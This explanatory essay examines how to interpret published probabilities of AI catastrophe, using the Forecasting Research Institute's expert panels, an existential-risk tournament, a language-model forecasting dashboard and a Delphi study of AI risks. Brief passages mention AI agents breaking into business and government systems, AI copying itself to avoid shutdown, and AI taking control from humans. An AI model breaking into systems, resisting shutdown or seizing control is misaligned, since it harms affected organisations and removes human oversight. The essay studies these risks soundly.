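# The probability of a worldwide AI disaster, and how to decide on it

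## What a risk percentage has to say before it can be used

AI researchers, professional forecasters and survey respondents have published many estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a worldwide disaster, informally called P(doom), short for "probability of doom". The Canadian newspaper L'Express lists 0.1 percent, 10 percent and 100 percent among the figures in recent circulation. The estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because they are estimating the probability of different events, over different periods and under different assumptions. A reader who sees only the percentages cannot tell real disagreement from a difference in what is being estimated.

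The sentence "there is a 65 percent chance of major global disaster from AI" gives an exact number but leaves out what would count as a major disaster, by when it would have to happen, on what assumptions, who would suffer it, and how anybody arrived at 65. The figure here is only an illustration. The nearest published figures are the 62 and 70 percent for a major AI-caused harm by 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

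### The event, the period, the conditions and the people

A risk percentage can change substantially depending on which event it describes. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (Irish Times, 2026) cites a study of 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) and other experts. They estimated a 2.1 percent chance that AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population by the end of the century, and a 0.38 percent chance of human extinction.

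The word "catastrophe" does not specify the event being forecast, because studies set different thresholds for it. The experts whose views the University of Queensland (2026) reported used it to mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Another threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, is 800 times higher than the experts' threshold for deaths. Headlines are even less precise. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) gives a number and a date but no event. Its summary mentions threats to human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods, so readers cannot tell whether the 50% refers to extinction or to something far less severe, such as widespread job losses.

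Which event matters depends partly on the reader. The column *¿El fin de la humanidad por culpa de la IA?* in El Cronista advises people to decide first what the end of the world means to them. It points out that killing everyone would probably be quite hard, but that plenty of people see little difference between extinction and a disaster that kills billions.

A percentage also needs a time window. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compared rain forecasts with two years of records from 734 weather stations across the United States. Rain fell in about 22 percent of the 12-hour windows and about 31 percent of the 24-hour windows at the same stations over the same two years. The windows for AI risk vary far more. The Irish Times alone cites forecasts that run to 2030, to the end of this century and to 2200.

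A risk percentage also needs its conditions stated. The experts in the University of Queensland report judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to end in catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. These are conditional probabilities, which apply only if a stated condition holds. An overall forecast also requires the chance that the condition holds and the risk if it does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 10 percent without new safeguards and 2 percent with them, and that there is a 50 percent chance of safeguards being introduced. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 percent, so quoting 10 percent as the forecast overstates it. A low forecast may already assume that governments will intervene, in which case it is a poor argument against intervention.

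Finally, calling a disaster "global" doesn't specify how many people it would kill. The probability of the disaster equals one person's chance of dying in it only if it kills everyone. If the 65 percent refers to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, one person's chance of dying is 0.65 × 0.1, or 6.5 percent. If it refers to a disaster that kills a million people out of eight billion, that chance is about 1 in 12,000.

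### Counting and believing

Some percentages are frequencies. Bickel and colleagues got the 22 percent for rain by counting the windows with rain and dividing by the total number of windows. On the strictest frequentist view, a probability is nothing more than such a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes the logician John Venn, who wrote of the share of boys among births that probability "is nothing but that proportion".

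*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. His figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly he expects extinction. It can't be based on a count of past cases, because no AI disaster has killed even a tenth of humanity.

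Philosophers have traditionally used bets to explain what such figures mean. If a person's probability for an event is 10 percent, they consider 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. Bets can then expose inconsistent probabilities. Suppose someone gives 2 percent to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity and 5 percent to AI killing everyone. These figures are inconsistent because the first event includes the second. A trader could buy a ticket on the first event from this person for 2 cents, sell them a ticket on the second for 5, and keep the 3 cents whatever happens. But consistent probabilities can still be wildly wrong. Bets are also a strange way to measure the probability of the end of the world, because the winner could not collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed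 a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

A frequency depends on which cases forecasters count. The reference class is the set of past cases they treat as similar enough to learn from, and the base rate is how often the event occurred in that class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) give the example of car insurance. An insurer estimates one driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. The choice of data might shift the result by 20 percent, which insurers can accept. Narayanan and Kapoor find no usable class for human extinction through AI, though they concede that the difference from other forecasts is one of degree.

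Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies the event, and that this is a problem for subjective probabilities as well as frequencies. Subjective probabilities require no counting, but they can still depend on a choice of class. Someone who classes advanced AI as one more industrial technology will start from a different number than someone who classes it as a rival species.

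Published figures often combine many people's beliefs, and the method of combining them matters. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of AI researchers on extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of them answered 1 percent or less, the median was 10 percent, and the top quarter ranged from 25 to 100 percent. The mean could be anywhere between 9 and 34 percent, depending on how the answers are distributed within each quarter. A few respondents who are nearly certain of disaster can raise the mean a great deal without changing the median, which is a reason to prefer the median as a description of the typical respondent. But a reader who thought every respondent equally likely to be right would have to use the mean.

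### Why rain forecasts can be checked

The US National Weather Service defines its rain percentage as the chance of a measurable amount of precipitation, during a specified period, at any given point in the forecast area. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of what people in five cities think the phrase means. New York was the only city where a majority gave the standard reading, that rain follows in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 percent of the time. Despite this confusion, the percentage refers to a defined event, and anyone with a rain gauge can check whether it happened.

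That makes it possible to test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. One collects all the occasions on which a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain and counts how often it rained. If it rained about 30 percent of the time, and the match is as close at 10, 20 and every other value, the forecaster is well calibrated. Bickel and colleagues did this with almost 13 million forecasts from three providers. The National Weather Service's three-day forecasts for April to September gave an average chance of rain of about 16 percent, but it rained about 22 percent of the time. Most of its probabilities for those months also failed a strict test, in which the observed frequency had to fall within a range that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss one time in a hundred. With hundreds of thousands of forecasts that range is narrow, so forecasts that fail the test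 can still be useful. But the failures show that calibration is hard even for professionals who find out within days whether they were right.

Good calibration is also not enough. If it rains on 22 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 22 percent chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that American weather forecasters could express their own judgement in reliable probabilities, so a forecast can be checked even if it doesn't come from a formula. Forecasts of AI disaster can't be checked this way because there are no outcomes to compare them with. Extinction could happen only once, as *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a data scientist's article for The Conversation,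 points out. The article recommends reading such estimates mainly as rankings of one danger against another.

A single outcome is weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose a pessimist gives a 65 percent chance of disaster by 2050, an optimist gives 5 percent, and no disaster happens. The optimist gave that outcome a 95 percent chance and the pessimist gave it 35 percent, so it favors the optimist by less than three to one. The pessimist can fairly reply that events with a 35 percent chance happen all the time. If the forecast is about extinction, the only outcome anyone could record is that it didn't happen by 2050.

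In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, makes vague predictions testable. He ties each forecast to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" for human extinction, which would leave nobody to check the forecast. Tetlock now takes part in a project that also asks for forecasts of smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds lost, which people could check. Using those results to judge forecasts of an event that kills a billion people assumes that skill at predicting smaller disasters carries over, and the smaller cases alone cannot confirm that.

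### From one year to many

Forecasts with different windows become comparable once one converts them to an annual risk. Let *h* be the chance of the event in one year, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through a year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years, if *h* stays the same, is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The risk over the whole period is what remains:

risk over *T* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

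A risk of 4 percent a year comes to about 62 percent over 24 years (1 − 0.96^24). Multiplying 4 percent by 24 gives 96 percent, which is too high because the event can happen for the first time only once.

A total risk *r* over *T* years converts back to an annual risk *h* with the formula *h* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/*T*). A 10 percent risk over ten years is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent a year. The same 10 percent by the end of 2030, roughly four years away, is about 2.6 percent a year. The 65 percent risk is a little over 4 percent a year if the window closes at the end of 2050, about 24 years away. It is 10 percent a year over ten years, and only 1.4 percent a year if the window runs to the end of the century. All of these annual rates fit the original sentence equally well.

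The conversion assumes a constant risk, which is often doubtful. Freitas-Groff (2023), who collected benchmarks for AI risk, treats many dangers as yearly risks but separates those tied to a one-time event. If the danger came from the first release of a particular system, a yearly average would not match the risk in any actual year. Timing also matters for planning. A risk of 10 percent a year for ten years, followed by complete safety, also gives a 65 percent chance of disaster by 2050, but the chance in the first four years is 34 percent, compared with 16 percent if the risk is constant.

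In the rain records, the chance of rain was 22 percent in 12 hours. The formula gives 1 − 0.78², or 39 percent, for 24 hours, but the observed figure was 31 percent. This implies that after a dry daytime window, the chance of rain in the rest of the day was only about 12 percent. It was lower because a dry daytime is a sign of settled weather. Some years of powerful AI without a disaster might likewise be a sign that the risk was lower than people feared, or they might only mean that the dangerous system had not yet arrived.

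### Probability and loss

The size of a risk depends on both its probability and how much would be lost. The usual measure is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. A 65 percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people has an expected loss of 650,000 lives. A 0.38 percent chance of one that kills all eight billion has an expected loss of about 30 million, more than forty times as many, even without counting any value one places on the generations who would never be born.

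The benefit to weigh against the cost of an action is the amount by which it lowers the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause. The expected loss alone is not enough to decide whether to act. For the same disaster, a measure that lowers the probability from 2 percent to 1 saves as much as one that lowers it from 65 to 64, while a measure that leaves it at 65 saves nobody.

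## The forecasting panel that gave 62 percent for one event and 2 percent for another

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed one panel about two AI disasters. The median expert gave the first a 62 percent chance of happening by the end of 2050 and the second a 2 percent chance. Most of the gap comes from how the events were defined, since the first requires as few as 50 deaths and the second about 800 million.

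### Who answered, and what they were paid for

The respondents belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its staff drew up lists of computer scientists who work on AI, economists, employees of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Most earlier surveys of AI experts had gone only to people who had published at computer science conferences. By November 2025 the panel had 339 experts. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, many of whom finished in the top 2 percent of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. In a typical wave, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered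 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the lists, or 7 percent, had completed a survey when Murphy and colleagues published their paper. Experts who agree to answer long questionnaires about AI may differ from those who decline, so the institute reweights the answers to make the respondents match the lists on recorded characteristics. Murphy and colleagues found that this left their main results unchanged. But reweighting can't correct for anything the lists don't record, such as how worried a person already was about AI.

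The panelists do take their time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster 90. They also earn more if their forecasts turn out to be accurate, under what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The best-known rule charges a forecaster the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The penalty they should expect is

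*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term on the right depends on the reported probability, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. But the rule can't be used to score a forecast until the outcome is known, which for a forecast about 2050 will be too late to affect anyone's pay this decade.

### Fifty deaths or 100 billion dollars

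The panel's ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The public's lower figure fits the first three waves, in which the public expected slower AI progress than the experts did on most questions.

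The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen if it happened at all. Given that condition, both experts and superforecasters put the chance at 25 percent by 2031 and 50 percent by 2035. The experts' overall chance of such an event by 2035 is therefore about half of 62 percent, or 31 percent. This is approximate because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the products. The experts' answers are close to a constant risk of 4 percent a year.

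Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The survey closed before the disclosures that AI companies made in the following months. AI agents built by four companies, including OpenAI and Google, broke into hundreds of business and government computer systems in Australia and the United States during 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Panelists might give a higher figure today.

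The definition's two thresholds differ greatly in severity. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so one crash that investigators blamed on an AI system would meet the definition. A loss of $100 billion is almost five times the cybercrime losses the FBI recorded for all of 2025. In its later work on AI risk, the institute treats $220 billion in damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths. The 62 percent therefore covers everything from a bad accident to an economic shock, and the accident could happen much more easily.

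The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that certain laws on frontier AI use 50 deaths, along with a billion dollars in damage, as thresholds in defining a "critical incident" or "critical risk". He and his co-authors adopted both thresholds for their study of AI-enabled terrorism. Such a threshold makes sense in a law because a regulator wants to hear about an accident long before anything worse happens, but it also means that an event with 50 deaths can have an alarming official name.

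### A tenth of humanity

The panel's other question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median was 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the experts gave 4.2 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100.

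A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, 16 million times the 50 deaths in the other question. The two forecasts are consistent because any AI disaster that kills 800 million people also kills at least 50. Dividing 2 by 62 suggests that, if an AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the experts see only about a 3 percent chance that AI also kills a tenth of humanity by then.

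Even an honest journalist could make the 62 percent sound much more frightening. The institute calls the smaller event a "major AI-driven harm event". A sub-editor could shorten that to "major AI disaster", and might add "global" because the panel's forecast covers the whole world. The average of the experts' 62 percent and the superforecasters' 70 percent is 66, which a writer could round to 65. The headline would then be "a 65 percent chance of major global disaster from AI". The word "catastrophe" would also be defensible, since the University of Queensland's experts, 272 of them according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), applied it to losses above $100 billion. But many readers would picture something like the deaths of 800 million people, to which the panel's experts gave 2 percent.

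Counting only the minimum number of deaths for each event, the expected loss is 16 million lives for the event given 2 percent and 31 lives for the event given 62 percent. It is therefore a mistake to find the 2 percent reassuring because it is so much smaller than 62.

### Slow progress and rapid progress

The institute also asked for the risk of the larger catastrophe under different assumptions about how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity were:

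| Assumption about AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. The 10 percent in the bottom row is another number that could easily appear in a headline without the condition that progress is rapid.

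A forecast without assumptions should be an average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is. An earlier wave offers rough weights. The experts' average answers were 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid, which leaves 49 percent for a moderate scenario in between. These are not quite probabilities. The institute had asked what the panelists themselves would say in 2030 about which scenario had come true, and after readers pointed out the difference it revised the text of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. They will do for an illustration. If *m* is the risk by 2050 under moderate progress, then

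0.28 × 1 + 0.49 × *m* + 0.23 × 5 = 2

which gives *m* ≈ 1.2 percent. More than half of the 2 percent (0.23 × 5 = 1.15) comes from the rapid scenario, although it has less than a quarter of the weight. Someone who is sure that progress will be rapid should read the bottom row and ignore the 2 percent altogether.

The table doesn't show how much safer the world would become if governments slowed AI down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes a conditional forecast, the chance of one thing if another turns out to be true, from a causal forecast, the effect of making that other thing true. Progress might be slow because companies ran out of money, a war cut off the supply of chips, or governments had agreed on strict controls. Each would affect the danger differently, and the experts' 1 percent for slow progress averages over all of them.

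In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some gave a low probability partly because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to adopt protective rules before that point. The panel as a whole gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

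Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Without such strictness, both sides could later claim to have been right.

### An earlier tournament and an attempt to settle the argument

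The institute had asked about the death of a tenth of humanity before. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term dangers, argued about them in teams and revised their numbers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians for an AI catastrophe on this scale. The 88 superforecasters who answered gave 0.01 percent by 2030, 0.73 percent by 2050 and 2.13 percent by 2100. The 30 AI experts gave 0.35, 5 and 12 percent. (The 2.1 and 0.38 percent that the Irish Times cited are the superforecasters' figures from this tournament.)

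The LEAP experts' 2 percent by 2050 falls between the two groups' estimates. The drop from the tournament experts' 5 percent may reflect who was asked rather than a decline in concern. The 30 tournament experts specialized in AI, while LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers, and a median of 30 answers can change considerably with different respondents.

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Besides giving their own forecasts, participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and they scored higher the closer they came. People with high scores tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of the catastrophe by 2100 at 3 percent instead of 12, but that group was only five people. Hadshar raises a more serious doubt.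 Superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters well, and they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Knowing their colleagues' views helps them predict the future only if those views are right.

The gap between the groups could have come from a lack of time or from misunderstanding. To find out, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023, a method called adversarial collaboration. The participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which is a different event from the death of a tenth of humanity. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The skeptics worked a median of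 80 hours and the worried group 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

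Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, because the skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, including extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being, at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about speed, since a forecaster who expects the same disaster four centuries later can honestly report a tiny risk by 2100.

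### What a good record can and cannot show

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Language models scored much higher than the forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

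LEAP's experts may be making the same mistake. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts' median forecasts in the first three waves implied much slower progress than the leaders of the main AI companies expect. A reader who thinks the leaders are closer to the truth should give the rapid scenario more weight than the experts did, but even giving it all the weight yields only 5 percent by 2050. These errors would justify a higher estimate only if people who misjudge how fast AI improves also misjudge how dangerous the improved AI would be, which may be true but can't be established from test scores.

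A good record on ordinary questions is evidence of skill. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study of about a million settled forecasts from four platforms. In 12 subject areas, the stated probabilities generally matched how often the events occurred. The study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, and the forecasts covered periods of hours to years. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical and economic questions over similarly short periods.

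Forecasters also have little chance to demonstrate skill on rare events. Under the squared penalty, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* raises their expected penalty by (*p* − *q*)². Reporting 50 percent instead of 60 adds 0.01, while reporting 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent adds about 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much, even though it understates the risk tenfold. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent score over hundreds of questions and still be unable to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000. For an event that kills a tenth of humanity, those risks correspond to 8 million and 800,000 expected deaths.

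*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that no validated method supports such numbers. Narayanan also advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. The two positions are consistent because most of the panel's questions are about things that someone will measure. In the ninth wave, for instance, the median expert predicted that the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the two forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. People can use the FBI's figures to check the panel's accuracy on at least one kind of harm from AI years before anyone can judge its forecast for 2050.

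### Asking the machines

On September 11, 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which language models forecast the risks. It uses four of the highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities. The first four were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short justification. The models repeat this every week, and the dashboard shows the median of their four forecasts.

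At the launch, the models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The last two are more than double the LEAP experts' forecasts of 2 and 5 percent. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Harford gives the dashboard's figure for 2050 as less than 5 percent, perhaps because he looked in a different week, so anyone who quotes AIRO should give the date.

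The case for listening to the models is their record. In July 2026 the institute announced that the best of them had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the institute means the remaining difference is too small to tell from chance. He had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, and he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

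Like the human record, ForecastBench contains no settled questions about the death of a tenth of humanity. The four models' forecasts are also not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text and any of them may come across the LEAP forecasts while searching the web. When the models assume that AI capabilities improve faster than they expect over the next six months, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, but such conditional forecasts deserve extra caution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute found about a year ago that the language models of the time did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed there thought that the models still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

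AIRO's more original feature is the series of smaller thresholds that Harford mentions, which begins at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. For each threshold, the models forecast the total harm from AI-related incidents, counting illness and economic damage of equivalent size as well as deaths. An earlier working paper from the institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used a threshold in the same range. In it, the median expert in biology and biosecurity put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over 24 years, those risks come to about 7 and 30 percent.

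The steps in between matter because they show how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. If disasters strike independently, LEAP's 62 percent chance of at least one by 2050 implies an average of 0.97 disasters (−ln 0.38), and its 2 percent chance of the larger kind implies an average of 0.02. The larger disaster is 16 million times deadlier but only 48 times rarer. If one ignores the $100 billion alternative and spreads that decline evenly over the range, each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster only 1.7 times rarer. About half of the AI disasters that kill at least 50 people would then kill at least 1,000.

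People could check this claim. If five AI disasters each killed at least 50 people, the even pattern gives only a 3 percent chance that none would kill as many as 1,000, so that result would be evidence against the pattern. A steeper decline would put the probability of 800 million deaths far below 2 percent. The evidence would come slowly, since the experts' 62 percent amounts to about one disaster in 24 years. Losses of a billion pounds should accumulate faster, so AIRO's lowest thresholds are the most useful to watch.

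If small and large disasters have different causes, we would learn little about the largest from even a long record of small ones. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system deliberately taking control from humans, would have different causes from a power cut due to faulty software. Forecasters who worry mainly about engineered pandemics or AI takeovers could see twenty years of modest accidents without changing their estimate.

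## The Delphi study of 272 experts and the chance of catastrophe by 2030

In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk how likely each of 24 dangers was to lead to catastrophe within five years. An outcome could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The highest average estimate for any danger was 21.5 percent. When news outlets covered the study the following July, some gave the impression that experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI killing millions of people.

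### Three anonymous rounds

The Delphi method is a way to collect expert opinion on questions with little data. Each expert anonymously answers a questionnaire and gives reasons. The organizers then show the group the spread of answers and the reasons, and everyone answers again. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous expert's view carries no extra weight. Answering again also lets people who misread a definition or overlooked an argument change their answers, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

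*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of one another's ratings, the written comments, and summaries produced at least partly by an AI. The form was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

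For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert might put 10 points on minor, 50 on substantial, 30 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The published chance of catastrophe is the mean number of points the experts put on catastrophic.

The experts answered for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organizations and governments carry on as they are, without additional measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short on purpose, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They didn't ask how likely either scenario was, so nobody can combine the two sets of answers into an overall forecast.

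The experts rated only risks they said they knew about. Dangerous capabilities had 120 raters, weapons and cyberattacks had 84, and environmental harm had only 34.

### The answers

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. The table lists the five risks the researchers ranked as most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95 percent interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
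|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the averages might have changed if the researchers had recruited different experts of the same kind. They don't measure how wrong such experts might be. The intervals are wide enough that the order of the top few risks is uncertain.

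With pragmatic mitigations, the five risks that stayed above 10 percent were the first three in the table and two others, environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). All 24 risks stayed above 5 percent. Estimates fell furthest for many of the riskiest categories, perhaps because the experts thought those risks easier to reduce, or because the estimates started higher. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between these explanations. They describe the 10 percent line as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, but say that a risk of that size would count as "intolerable" under many safety frameworks.

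The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, which scores the levels of harm from 1 to 5 and averages them. These aren't the five risks most likely to end in catastrophe. A risk with 50 points on substantial harm (level 3) and 50 on severe harm (level 4) has a mean severity of 3.5, as does one with 75 points on substantial harm and 25 on catastrophic harm (level 5), but only the second has any chance of catastrophe. False information therefore made the top five with a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe, while misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, missed it with about 17 percent.

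The averages, including the 21.5 percent, also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe was. They set a formal test of consensus for their questions about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them, but not for the probabilities. On misaligned AI, one expert considered catastrophe "quite likely" under business as usual, while another doubted that AI tools could create their own goals yet.

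### A definition joined by "or"

A catastrophe in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale harm such as a global collapse of democracy. The full scale lists ten areas of harm, including infrastructure, the environment and privacy.

When a definition joins its parts with "or", the probability of the whole is at least that of the most likely part, and the other parts may add almost nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert puts the chance of a million deaths at 1 percent, of $100 billion in losses at 15 percent and of a civilizational harm at 8 percent. The chance of at least one is then between 15 percent, if the other two happen only alongside the losses, and 24 percent, if no two ever happen together. This expert could answer 21.5 percent while thinking a million deaths very unlikely. The published averages don't show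 how much of the 21.5 percent is about deaths, because the experts gave one answer for all ten areas together.

The parts also differ greatly in size. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value that US agencies use when they assess safety rules, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. Even at the $2.2 million per death that the Forecasting Research Institute uses, the loss is 22 times the threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the parts may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The top level also has no upper limit, so it includes both a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity.

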